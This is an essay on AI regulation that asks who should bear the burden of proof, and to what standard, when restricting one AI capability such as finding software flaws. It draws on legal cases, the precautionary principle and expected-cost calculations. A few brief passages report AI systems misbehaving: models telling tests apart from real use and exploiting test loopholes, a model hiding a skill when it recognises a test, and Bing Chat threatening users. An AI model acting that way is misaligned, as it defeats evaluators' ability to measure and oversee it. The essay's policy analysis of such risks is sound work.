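# Who bears the burden of proof when restricting individual AI capabilities

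## What a burden of proof settles when one capability is in dispute

A burden of proof is a rule that determines which party loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Courts use such rules, as do the agencies that license pesticides and nuclear plants. A capability is one of the thousands of things an AI system can do, considered apart from the rest of the system. The same problem arises when a capability looks dangerous, such as finding flaws in other people's software or editing photographs of real people. An official, a judge, or the company itself then has to decide whether to restrict it, which means disabling it, limiting who may use it, or permitting it only under conditions.

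The evidence for that decision tends to come late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A burden of proof only settles what the decision-maker should do without that evidence. People often confuse it with three other choices.

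### Four separate choices

The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced, as a dispute over special education shows. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district's plan for their disabled son was inadequate, so they enrolled him in a private school and asked the district to reimburse the tuition. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden, and ruled for the district. After a federal court put the burden on the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the party asking for relief. The Court called this the burden of persuasion, which is what most people mean by "burden of proof".

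The burden of production is a lighter duty to present enough evidence for the question to deserve consideration. Some courts have asked for no more than a "scintilla", according to *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. American pesticide hearings give the two burdens to different parties. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Order of proceeding and burden of proof*, whoever wants to cancel an approved pesticide must go first and present an affirmative case, but the ultimate burden of persuasion rests with the side defending the approval. A challenger therefore cannot just demand that the manufacturer prove safety again, but once the challenger has made a case, the defending side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

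The default determines what happens to the capability when nobody has proved anything. In special-education disputes like the Schaffers', a "stay-put" rule keeps the child in the current placement until the hearing ends, regardless of who has the burden. A pesticide approval likewise stands until someone challenges it, so the product stays approved by default even though its defenders carry the burden of persuasion. For AI, the default could easily matter more than the burden, because developers replace their leading models within months and a slow hearing might leave the default in force for a model's whole commercial life.

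The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the party with the burden to win. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor in the Washington area had to show that its sales representatives were exempt from overtime pay. The lower courts required "clear and convincing" evidence, and the company lost. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the ordinary civil standard was enough, a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The ruling left the burden on the company and changed only how strong its evidence had to be. Courts keep the higher standard for cases where a statute or the Constitution requires it, and for a few others, usually ones in which the government takes unusual coercive action against an individual.

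The standard of proof also determines how often the burden matters. Let p be the probability, in the official's judgment, that a capability does more harm than good, and let s be the level of confidence that the party with the burden has to produce. If the regulator has the burden, the capability is turned off only when p is above s. If the developer has it, the capability stays on only when 1 − p is above s, which means p is below 1 − s. When p is between 1 − s and s, neither side can meet the standard, so whichever side has the burden loses. If the standard is "more likely than not", s is 0.5 and that range shrinks to a single point, the exact tie. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in *Schaffer* that very few cases will be in equipoise, so the burden should rarely matter under that standard. At s = 0.75 (an illustrative number, since courts put these standards in words), the range runs from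 0.25 to 0.75, which probably includes most disputes about new AI capabilities.

### Where one capability ends

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the trained engine, from an AI system, which is that engine plus everything around it, such as the user interface and the content filters. A safeguard leaves a capability in the system but blocks or monitors its dangerous uses. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with safeguards that pass risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.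 The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is therefore wrong, because the public version still had those capabilities, although the article itself correctly describes that version as blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

A capability is also different from a tendency, so switching off one skill will not stop a system from taking excessive risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates what a system can do from its propensities, such as how much risk it tends to take, and finds that systems with similar capabilities perform differently when their propensities differ.

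Legislators have mostly regulated something broader than a single capability. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have attached duties to whole models trained with more than a set amount of computing. A Texas bill, HB 1709, attached them to uses, such as decisions about jobs and loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare these approaches and prefer to regulate companies, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A restriction on one capability leaves the rest of the model running, but it applies whatever the user's purpose, so it stops security testers as well as thieves. A rule about uses would forbid the theft but leave the capability available.

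Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the dangerous properties of AI models are still murky and contested, and that a law that applies only once a model has such a property gives developers a reason not to look for it. This is a strong argument against using a dangerous capability as the trigger for all oversight. It is weaker when somebody has already produced evidence about one skill and the question is what to do next, though even then a developer who expects the skill to be restricted has little reason to publish the tests.

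Overlapping skills are a harder problem. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to find software flaws. The skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, so there is no obvious part to remove. The same skill serves both attackers and defenders, because a system has to understand a flaw before it can fix it. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

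Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, measured the overlap between attack and repair skills. They had three AI systems try to attack and repair each of 209 publicly known flaws. The system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and the one built on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. With an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, repairs came out slightly ahead, 175 to 161, but the gap is too small to be sure of. On a separate set of five test environments that were not public, repair scored higher in two and attack in three. A model may therefore favour defenders on one kind of software and not on another. Skill at one job also doesn't guarantee skill at the other. In the non-public environments, the system built on the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max averaged 0.53 out of 1 for attack and zero for repair. Still,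 all three systems in the main comparison had both skills, as each successfully attacked more than half of the 209 flaws and repaired more than half. The experiment did not test whether a developer could remove the attack skill and keep the repair skill.

One possible boundary is between finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and then chain those blocks together. This boundary is better than "cybersecurity", but it also doesn't cleanly separate offensive work from defensive work, because the bug reports that Mosk describes, which help defenders, include a working exploit.

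### What a restriction can look like, and what nobody can take back

| Form | What it does | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal in training | Takes the skill out of the model, or keeps it from forming | More training |
| Refusal | Leaves the skill in the model but turns down risky requests | A looser filter, or some retraining |
| Vetted access | Gives the skill only to approved users | A longer list of users |
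| Age limit | Shuts out users below a set age | A change to the rule |
| Conditional permit | Allows the skill while the holder meets set terms, such as monitoring | New terms |
| Withdrawal | Turns the skill off for everyone | Switching it back on |

All of these are reversible as long as the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Withdrawal can be among the quickest to reverse, though it sounds the most drastic. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control order, and access was back by July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

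Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models come with "no undo button". A regulator can order the developer to take the file down, but copies already downloaded remain. The model's refusals are also unreliable, because anyone with the weights can try to remove them through further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, and a hosted model by how its provider runs it. By that standard, the same skill would count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

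Even a reversible restriction can do lasting harm, because restoring defenders' access to a capability does not undo break-ins that happened in the meantime. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected large US firms in spring 2026 and kept it from everyone else. Firms with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms without it, and took no longer to fix them. Anthropic did not choose the firms at random, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is harder to doubt. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the worst case, in which attackers with frontier AI target a country whose defenders have lost access to it because of another state's export decision.

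### Before release, after release, and two ways to be wrong

A legislator also has to say when the proof is due. The law can require developers to prove their case before releasing a capability, or it can allow the release and take up the question only if somebody challenges it. Aviation works the first way, but in AI, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), people assume that a deployment is valid until something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches, at least on paper. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, developers of high-risk systems must go through safety processes before anyone uses the system, and users must suspend it if risks emerge later.

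Gathering evidence has drawbacks both before and after a model is released. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Evidence from real use is better, but the harm may have begun by the time it is collected.

Approval can shift the burden of proof or leave it where it was. In American nuclear licensing, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof* section places it on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. A company must therefore justify the licence it wants, but anyone who later seeks an order against the company must justify that order. In pesticide hearings, the burden of persuasion stays with the product's defenders even after approval. For AI, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes several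 proposals to put the burden on providers, on the ground that they know their own models best.

Whoever has the burden of proof needs a more specific claim to prove than "this capability is dangerous." The useful measure is marginal risk, which is the risk with the capability available minus the risk without it. The situation without the capability is the baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide a case before anyone has measured anything. Mosk states explicitly that the Glasswing estimates compare Mythos Preview with the other AI tools firms already had, not with a world without AI. The second comparison would make the same model look both more useful and more dangerous.

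The two possible mistakes are wrongful restriction, which disables a capability that would have done more good than harm, and wrongful release, which leaves on a capability that does more harm than good. Reducing one usually means accepting more of the other. Anthropic made this trade openly with Fable 5 by setting the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

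### An invented case

A company plans to add a feature to its hosted coding assistant that finds flaws in the software of water-pump controllers. In the company's own trial, engineers at water utilities fixed more security flaws with the feature than without it. In the regulator's trial, novices with the feature got somewhat further into a mock pumping station, but the groups were small, and some novices without it did nearly as well using tools already on the market. After reading both studies, an official is 55 percent confident that the capability would do more harm than good, but the statute requires 75 percent confidence to restrict it.

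Suppose an official is 55 percent confident that a capability's harm outweighs its good and 45 percent confident of the opposite, and the statute requires the side with the burden of proof to bring the official to 75 percent. Neither side has reached that level, so the capability stays off if the developer has the burden and goes on if the regulator has it. If the statute required only "more likely than not", the official would keep the capability off in both cases, because 55 percent meets that standard and 45 percent does not.

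## Deciding who starts with the burden

In a case like the pump-controller tool, the side with the burden of proof loses. Legislators usually decide which side bears it before anyone has built the tool. Many of their arguments come from environmental law, where "precautionary principle" refers to two very different rules.

### Two rules with one name

The weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). A government facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This does not shift the burden of proof. A regulator could follow Principle 15 and still have to show that a capability will probably do harm.

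The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed that once an activity raises threats of harm, "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should have to prove its case. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the organisers' announcement, explains that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left people who got hurt with the difficult job of proving the cause.

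Unlike the Rio Declaration, the Wingspread Statement doesn't require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective. Read literally, it would put the burden of proof on AI developers even for translation, because translation helps scammers write to victims in other languages. Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version but limits it to serious threats. He would presume in favour of regulating products that pose such threats, and let the seller overcome that presumption. Somebody would then have to show that the threat is serious before the seller had to show anything, much as the challenger goes first in an American pesticide hearing.

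International law does not settle who starts with the burden of proof. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, and that developers should bear the burden of proof before they put a product on the market. They concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to do so in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. There is firmer support for the weak version, which lets governments act before the evidence is conclusive. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted restrictions on products when studies were inconclusive, and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has let governments rely on a respected minority of scientists. A government may therefore restrict a capability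 on limited evidence, but if it wants developers to bear the burden of proof, it will probably have to pass a law that says so.

### The developer has the information, or can get it

Druzin and colleagues borrow their main argument from Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented in 1995 when New Zealand tried to reopen a case about French nuclear tests. He thought the burden should fall on the party causing the danger, because that party may hold most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues say the same of AI developers, who "should fully understand" the threat their products pose before selling them.

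Developers often don't understand their models' capabilities, as Mythos Preview's unplanned skill at finding software flaws shows. But they can investigate them by testing the model without its filters before release and reading the logs afterwards, while outsiders see only what the developer allows.

American chemical regulation shows what can happen when the government has the burden of proof and industry has the data. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. According to Sachs, it had restricted five under that standard by 2011. Basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals on the market. Ordering a company to run tests took the agency two to ten years. Manufacturers had good reason not to test their chemicals, since a bad result would help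 both the regulator and anyone who wanted to sue. Sachs cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who calls this "strategic ignorance".

Nobody knows how many of the 84,000 chemicals deserved restriction, so the total of five restrictions in 35 years doesn't prove that the law failed. The missing data are better evidence of failure. The burden of proof also wasn't the only cause. A federal appeals court struck down the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991 partly because the agency had not fully analysed the costs and benefits of milder measures. An agency with the same burden but simpler procedures might have restricted more chemicals.

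The European Union dealt with the missing data through its REACH regulation, which requires companies to submit basic toxicity data for any chemical they make or import in quantities of ten tons or more, or stay out of the market. This is mainly a burden of production. The information argument clearly supports a similar duty for AI developers to test a suspicious capability and hand over the results. It gives less support to ruling against developers whenever the results are inconclusive, because by then the regulator has the results too.

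The gap never closes completely, because developers choose how hard to test and what to report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing dangers down, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. It also cites Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

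Even a legal duty to report incidents may not keep regulators informed. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks unclear wording in the Act may be partly to blame. Whatever the reason, a regulator that must prove danger cannot use evidence from incidents it never hears about. A sensible compromise would be to give the developer the benefit of the doubt only if it has run the required tests and disclosed the results.

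Sometimes the government knows more than the developer. It may have intelligence about which groups are planning attacks, and a developer cannot answer evidence it has never seen. Critics made this complaint in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026) calls the government's concerns "non-public" and "unexplained", and argues that companies will hold back new models if they cannot tell what would trigger the next order. In that case the regulator had the secret evidence, so the information argument would have put the burden on the regulator.

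### Profit, and harm that comes too late to undo

Sachs also argues on moral grounds that a company that profits by exposing other people to danger owes them a justification first. The libertarian writer Ronald Bailey mocked this idea by imagining a "Federal Leaping Commission" that would license anyone who wanted to leap. Sachs replies that the joke overlooks activities that harm other people, such as a power plant's mercury pollution. Similarly, when a break-in starts with an AI model, the hospital whose records get stolen may never have used the model or agreed to the risk.

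Lawsuits could in principle make the developer pay for harm afterwards, which would remove the need for proof in advance. But they work badly when the harm is spread over many people, its cause is hard to trace, or the damage exceeds what the company owns. Competition makes this worse because, as Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality*, pressure to move quickly can lead companies to spend too little on safety.

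I think profit alone is a weak reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. It is a good reason to make the developer pay for the tests, but when a developer loses a close case, its users and the people they protect lose too.

Irreversible harm is a stronger reason. In 1991, when climate science was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." If only the harm itself can provide proof, requiring proof before acting guarantees at least one disaster. A clean record is also weak reassurance. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

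This argument applies to some capabilities more than others. A developer can switch off a hosted photo editor within hours, although fake nude pictures already shared will keep circulating. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights. A restriction can also do permanent harm, for example if a hospital gets hacked while a tool that could have helped protect it is switched off.

### Nobody can prove that a capability is safe

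By 2023, people who work on AI safety were debating whether companies should have to prove their models safe, rather than leave outside testers to find the dangers. Sceptics answered that nobody knew what such a proof would look like, so requiring one would amount to a ban.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden on developers, though it avoids the word "proof". The regulator would name categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and the developer would have to present evidence that its activities stay below them. The paper's example thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for a major national security risk from AI-enabled hacking, 1 in 10,000 for serious misinformation and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The proposal is modelled on nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000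 years.

A threshold gives the developer a definite claim to prove, but the claim is hard to prove by testing. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take roughly 300,000 trials with no failures, and testers cannot stage a national cyberattack that many times. Reactor engineers avoid this problem by combining the failure records of pumps, valves and other parts, but a language model has no parts with such records.

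In 2024, Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems were highly vulnerable to people trying to trick them, and that research into models' inner workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Placing the burden on the developer, with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, would therefore have amounted to a ban. If a legislature wants to ban some capabilities, it should vote to do so openly.

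The objection is much weaker if the law requires proof of something less than safety. Sachs points out that the strong principle doesn't specify what the seller must prove. A statute could require proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that the product meets standards set in advance. A developer could realistically prove either for some capabilities.

Regulators also have difficulty showing that the risk is high. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book that Casper and colleagues quote, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. They use this argument against the precautionary principle. But if they are right, developers can't show that the probability is low, either. Whoever has the burden will then lose, and the lack of data gives no reason to assign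 it to one side rather than the other.

### Benefits that never arrive

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is the best-known defender of the opposite default, which he calls "permissionless innovation". In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he puts the burden of proof on those who favour precautionary regulation. The Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) lists his reasons, including his claims that innovation matters more than anything else to long-term human well-being and that people learn by trial and error. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that under strict precaution governments would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all dangerous at first, and people would never have learned from the failures that made them safer.

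Trial and error works well for planes because a crash is obvious, it kills a limited number of people, and investigators can usually work out what went wrong. It should work about as well for an AI capability whose failures are equally visible and limited, such as giving tax advice. It works less well for an AI's ability to find software flaws, because an intruder who uses it successfully has every reason to hide both the break-in and the tool.

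Thierer allows exceptions. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. He and Sachs would probably agree about a capability that had already caused a string of break-ins. They disagree about threats that would be serious but that nobody has yet shown to be real.

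Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism but argues that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. For example, banning nuclear power avoids accidents but increases the use of coal, and slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines but also deprives them of good ones.

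In one of his examples, a proposal to tighten the US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives annually. The cost per life saved would have been about $40 million at one end of that range and $1.8 million at the other. The head of the EPA also worried that the expense would push people onto private wells, some of which contained far more arsenic, so a rule of "better safe than sorry" could support either tightening the limit or leaving it alone.

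The same applies to the flaw-finding tool, since releasing it helps some attackers and blocking it hurts some defenders. Each choice "raises threats of harm" in Wingspread's sense, so the official who wants the restriction is also the proponent of a risky activity.

Sachs answers that Sunstein exaggerates, since a statute can make the seller prove that the benefits exceed the costs, which makes the trade-offs part of the case. Sachs is right that a burden of proof cannot paralyse anyone, because it always produces a loser and therefore a decision. But the precautionary principle does not justify making the developer the loser when both choices are dangerous. A legislator has to compare the dangers to justify that.

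Sunstein also explains why people tend to compare a new product's harms and benefits badly. We dislike a loss more than we like an equal gain, so we give more weight to the people the product harms than to those it would help. Thierer makes a related argument in an interview with the Manhattan Institute, saying that the best outcomes never come about if policy is based on fear of the worst ones.

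AI developers are rich, and they will argue loudly against losing any benefit they can charge for. The benefits most likely to go unmentioned are those that earn them little, such as fewer break-ins at small water utilities or free use by researchers of a model they can download. If a developer has the burden, the regulator should at least ask the people who would receive these benefits for evidence before ruling.

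### Who can afford the proof

A heavy burden of proof on developers might protect the large companies it was supposed to restrain, because they can spread the cost of testing over billions of dollars in revenue, which start-ups don't have. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers invoking precaution against American competitors who were more likely to plant genetically modified crops. The former White House adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it spreads fear to get rules that suit it. Anthropic's motives are hard to establish, but start-ups would find testing harder to afford even if those motives were good.

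Lawmakers have tried to reduce the burden on small companies with exemptions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply certain provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that this spares them the work. Revenue is also the wrong test for a single dangerous capability, because a five-person company can take a downloadable model and train it further to write exploits. It would be better to exempt harmless capabilities than small companies, and to have a public laboratory run the expensive tests for developers who can't pay.

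### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. It also sets out milestones for getting there, including research on the marginal risk of AI and a blueprint matching policies to different conditions. In practice, a regulator seeking to restrict a capability would bear a heavy burden of proof under this standard.

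Casper and colleagues replied in 2025 that industries have used such demands before. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper's claim that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic steps. They end by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign, and who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

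These examples show that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not how often the demand is mistaken, because tobacco and fossil fuels were included only after the harm turned out to be real. A fair count would also include false alarms and precautions that did damage. For example, Sunstein mentions that the Soviet relocation of 400,000 people after the Chernobyl accident may have caused more illness through anxiety and depression than it prevented.

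Casper and colleagues also allege that five of the seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI companies, had for-profit industry ties that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They write that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is no reason to postpone a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Disabling a capability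 is about as substantive as a rule can be, so they concede much of what Bommasani and his co-authors want on who should win a close case.

The remaining dispute is over whether anyone should force developers to produce evidence in the meantime. The 2024 article called for evaluations, monitoring and incident reports, but according to Casper and colleagues it gave regulators no particular role in them. Casper and colleagues would make these measures compulsory, and theirs is the stronger position, because a high standard of evidence is fair only if somebody has a duty to gather the evidence. Developers may object that they would be building the case against themselves. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say that any later restriction would be imposed because policymakers found the information persuasive.

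### The facts that should decide

None of these arguments supports putting the burden of proof on the same side for every capability. A legislator, or an agency with the power to choose, should look at five facts about the capability in question.

The easiest factor to establish is who can produce the evidence, and the answer may differ for different parts of the case. The developer can best measure what its model does. A water utility knows more about the damage an attack on its pumps would do, and the government knows more about who might attempt one. Each should have to produce the evidence it has, regardless of who bears the burden of persuasion.

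A release is reversible only if the harm can be undone as well as the software withdrawn. If a hosted capability does the same amount of damage each day, the total depends on how many days it takes to notice the problem and switch the capability off. When detection and repair are both quick, the regulator can reasonably bear the burden of proof, because a wrongful release won't last long. When the developer publishes the weights, or when the first misuse could kill people, the burden should move to the developer.

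The size of the worst case matters for a similar reason. Society can learn from a failure that embarrasses a company and loses it some money, but it may not get a second chance after an engineered epidemic. So a developer who wants to offer help with dangerous viruses should have to justify doing so, even if misuse is unlikely.

If a capability is available elsewhere, that is a reason to place the burden on whoever wants to restrict it. When several companies already sell the same capability, disabling it in one product removes little risk and still inconveniences that product's users. But every developer can make this argument by pointing to the others, so a regulator should also ask what would happen if it restricted them all. Even that would remove little risk if anyone can already download a model with the capability for free.

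How much people lose while a case is being decided depends on how long it takes and who has to wait. A six-month delay to a better photo filter is a small loss, but the same delay to a tool that finds flaws in hospital software could be a large one. A loss that large would justify giving the regulator the burden of proof, or at least letting hospitals use the tool while the case continues.

These facts can support different answers for a single capability, as they do for the pump-controller tool. If the company offers it only to vetted water utilities, the regulator should bear the burden once the company has handed over its test results, because the company can end access at any time and engineers in the trial fixed more flaws. If the company wants to publish the weights, it should bear the burden, because it could never take them back.

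Hosted access for the general public is the hardest case. A poisoned water supply is about as irreversible as harm gets, but some novices in the regulator's trial did nearly as well with tools already on the market. That probably puts the burden on the regulator for now. If the next version of the tool far outperforms those rivals, the burden should pass to the company.

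## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A regulator that bears the burden of proof needs to know how sure it has to be. In the pump-controller example, the statute required 75 percent confidence, but nothing in the example explained why the figure should be 75 rather than 5 or 95. The most defensible way to pick a number is to compare the harm that each of the two mistakes would cause.

### What each mistake costs

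As before, p is the probability that a capability does more harm than good, or is "dangerous" for short. Let H be the net harm of a wrongful release and B the benefit that people lose through a wrongful restriction, both over the same period, such as a year. Leaving the capability on carries an expected loss of p × H. Turning it off carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, since people lose out only if the capability was safe after all. Restricting is the better bet when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × B, which works out to:

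p > B / (B + H)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50 percent, and "more likely than not" is the right standard. Now suppose a wrongful restriction would cost $50 million and a wrongful release $1 billion. The threshold drops to 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percent, so the official should sometimes switch off a capability that is probably safe. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the worked example below.)

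The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. Two officials who could never agree on a dollar value for a poisoned reservoir may still agree that a wrongful release is about twenty times as bad as a wrongful restriction, which is enough to set the threshold at 4.8 percent.

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of harms that a standard of proof implies. Requiring a regulator to reach 75 percent confidence is justified on these grounds only if a wrongful restriction does three times as much harm as a wrongful release. A legislator would struggle to defend that ratio for a tool that might help somebody attack a water supply.

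Courts don't normally reason this way. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Louis Kaplow (2013) criticizes conventional burdens of proof for ignoring the consequences for social welfare, which are central to choosing the best threshold.

### One test under three rules

Suppose 2 percent of capabilities of a certain kind are dangerous, and a laboratory has a test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones.

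Out of 1,000 such capabilities, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test flags 16 of the dangerous ones and 98 of the safe ones, 114 in all. A flagged capability therefore has about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. That is lower than most people would guess for a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous capabilities. The chance is low because there are so many more safe capabilities to flag by mistake. Of the 886 that pass, 4 are dangerous, so a pass lowers p to about 0.45 percent.

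Three rules lead to three different outcomes from the same results:

| Rule | Flagged (p about 14%) | Passed (p about 0.45%) | Average loss per capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict if p is above 4.8% | Off | On | $8.9 million |
| Regulator must show danger is "more likely than not" | On | On | $20 million |
| Developer must show p is below 0.1% | Off | Off | $49 million |

The $8.9 million consists of $4 million from dangerous capabilities that the regulator misses (4 in 1,000, at $1 billion each) and $4.9 million from safe ones that it switches off (98 in 1,000, at $50 million each). Under the other two rules, the test doesn't change the outcome, so nobody has much reason to pay for it.

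More tests could change that. Two positive results would raise p to about 57 percent, enough for the regulator to win under "more likely than not". Two negative results would lower it to just over 0.1 percent, so the developer would need a third negative result. These figures assume the tests are independent. If a model hides a skill whenever it recognises a test, a second test of the same sort adds very little evidence.

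The 0.1 percent rule looks absurd only because of the costs in this example. It would be about right if a wrongful release cost 1,000 times as much as a wrongful restriction, which would be $50 billion on these figures. Help with engineering an epidemic could plausibly cause that much damage, unlike a photo editor.

Kaplow measures the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence turns up when the act is harmful, divided by how often it turns up when the act is benign. For a flag from the test above, the ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. In one of Kaplow's examples, evidence that appears in only 1 in 100 harmful cases is still strong if it appears in just 1 in 1,000 benign ones, a ratio of 10. Evidence that appears in 1 in 5 harmful cases suggests the act is benign if it appears in 4 in 5 benign ones. So when a developer reports that a safety test catches 80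 percent of dangerous skills, the official still needs to know the test's false-alarm rate. Drug regulators also have to consider false alarms when they decide how strong a trial result must be.

### The ladder of legal standards

Judges express standards of proof in words, so the percentages in this table are rough illustrations. The last column shows what each standard would imply about costs if the regulator had to meet it.

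| Standard, weakest first | What it means | Illustrative p | Implied costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to a problem, enough for American police to stop someone briefly | 20% | Wrongful release is 4 times as bad |
| Probable cause | Reasonable grounds for belief, enough for an arrest | 40% | Wrongful release is 1.5 times as bad |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | 50% | Equal |
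| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | 75% | Wrongful restriction is 3 times as bad |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative, as for a criminal conviction | 95% | Wrongful restriction is 19 times as bad |

Legislators can also write their own phrase, as the drafters of the FRONTIER Act did for AI with "adequate evidence".

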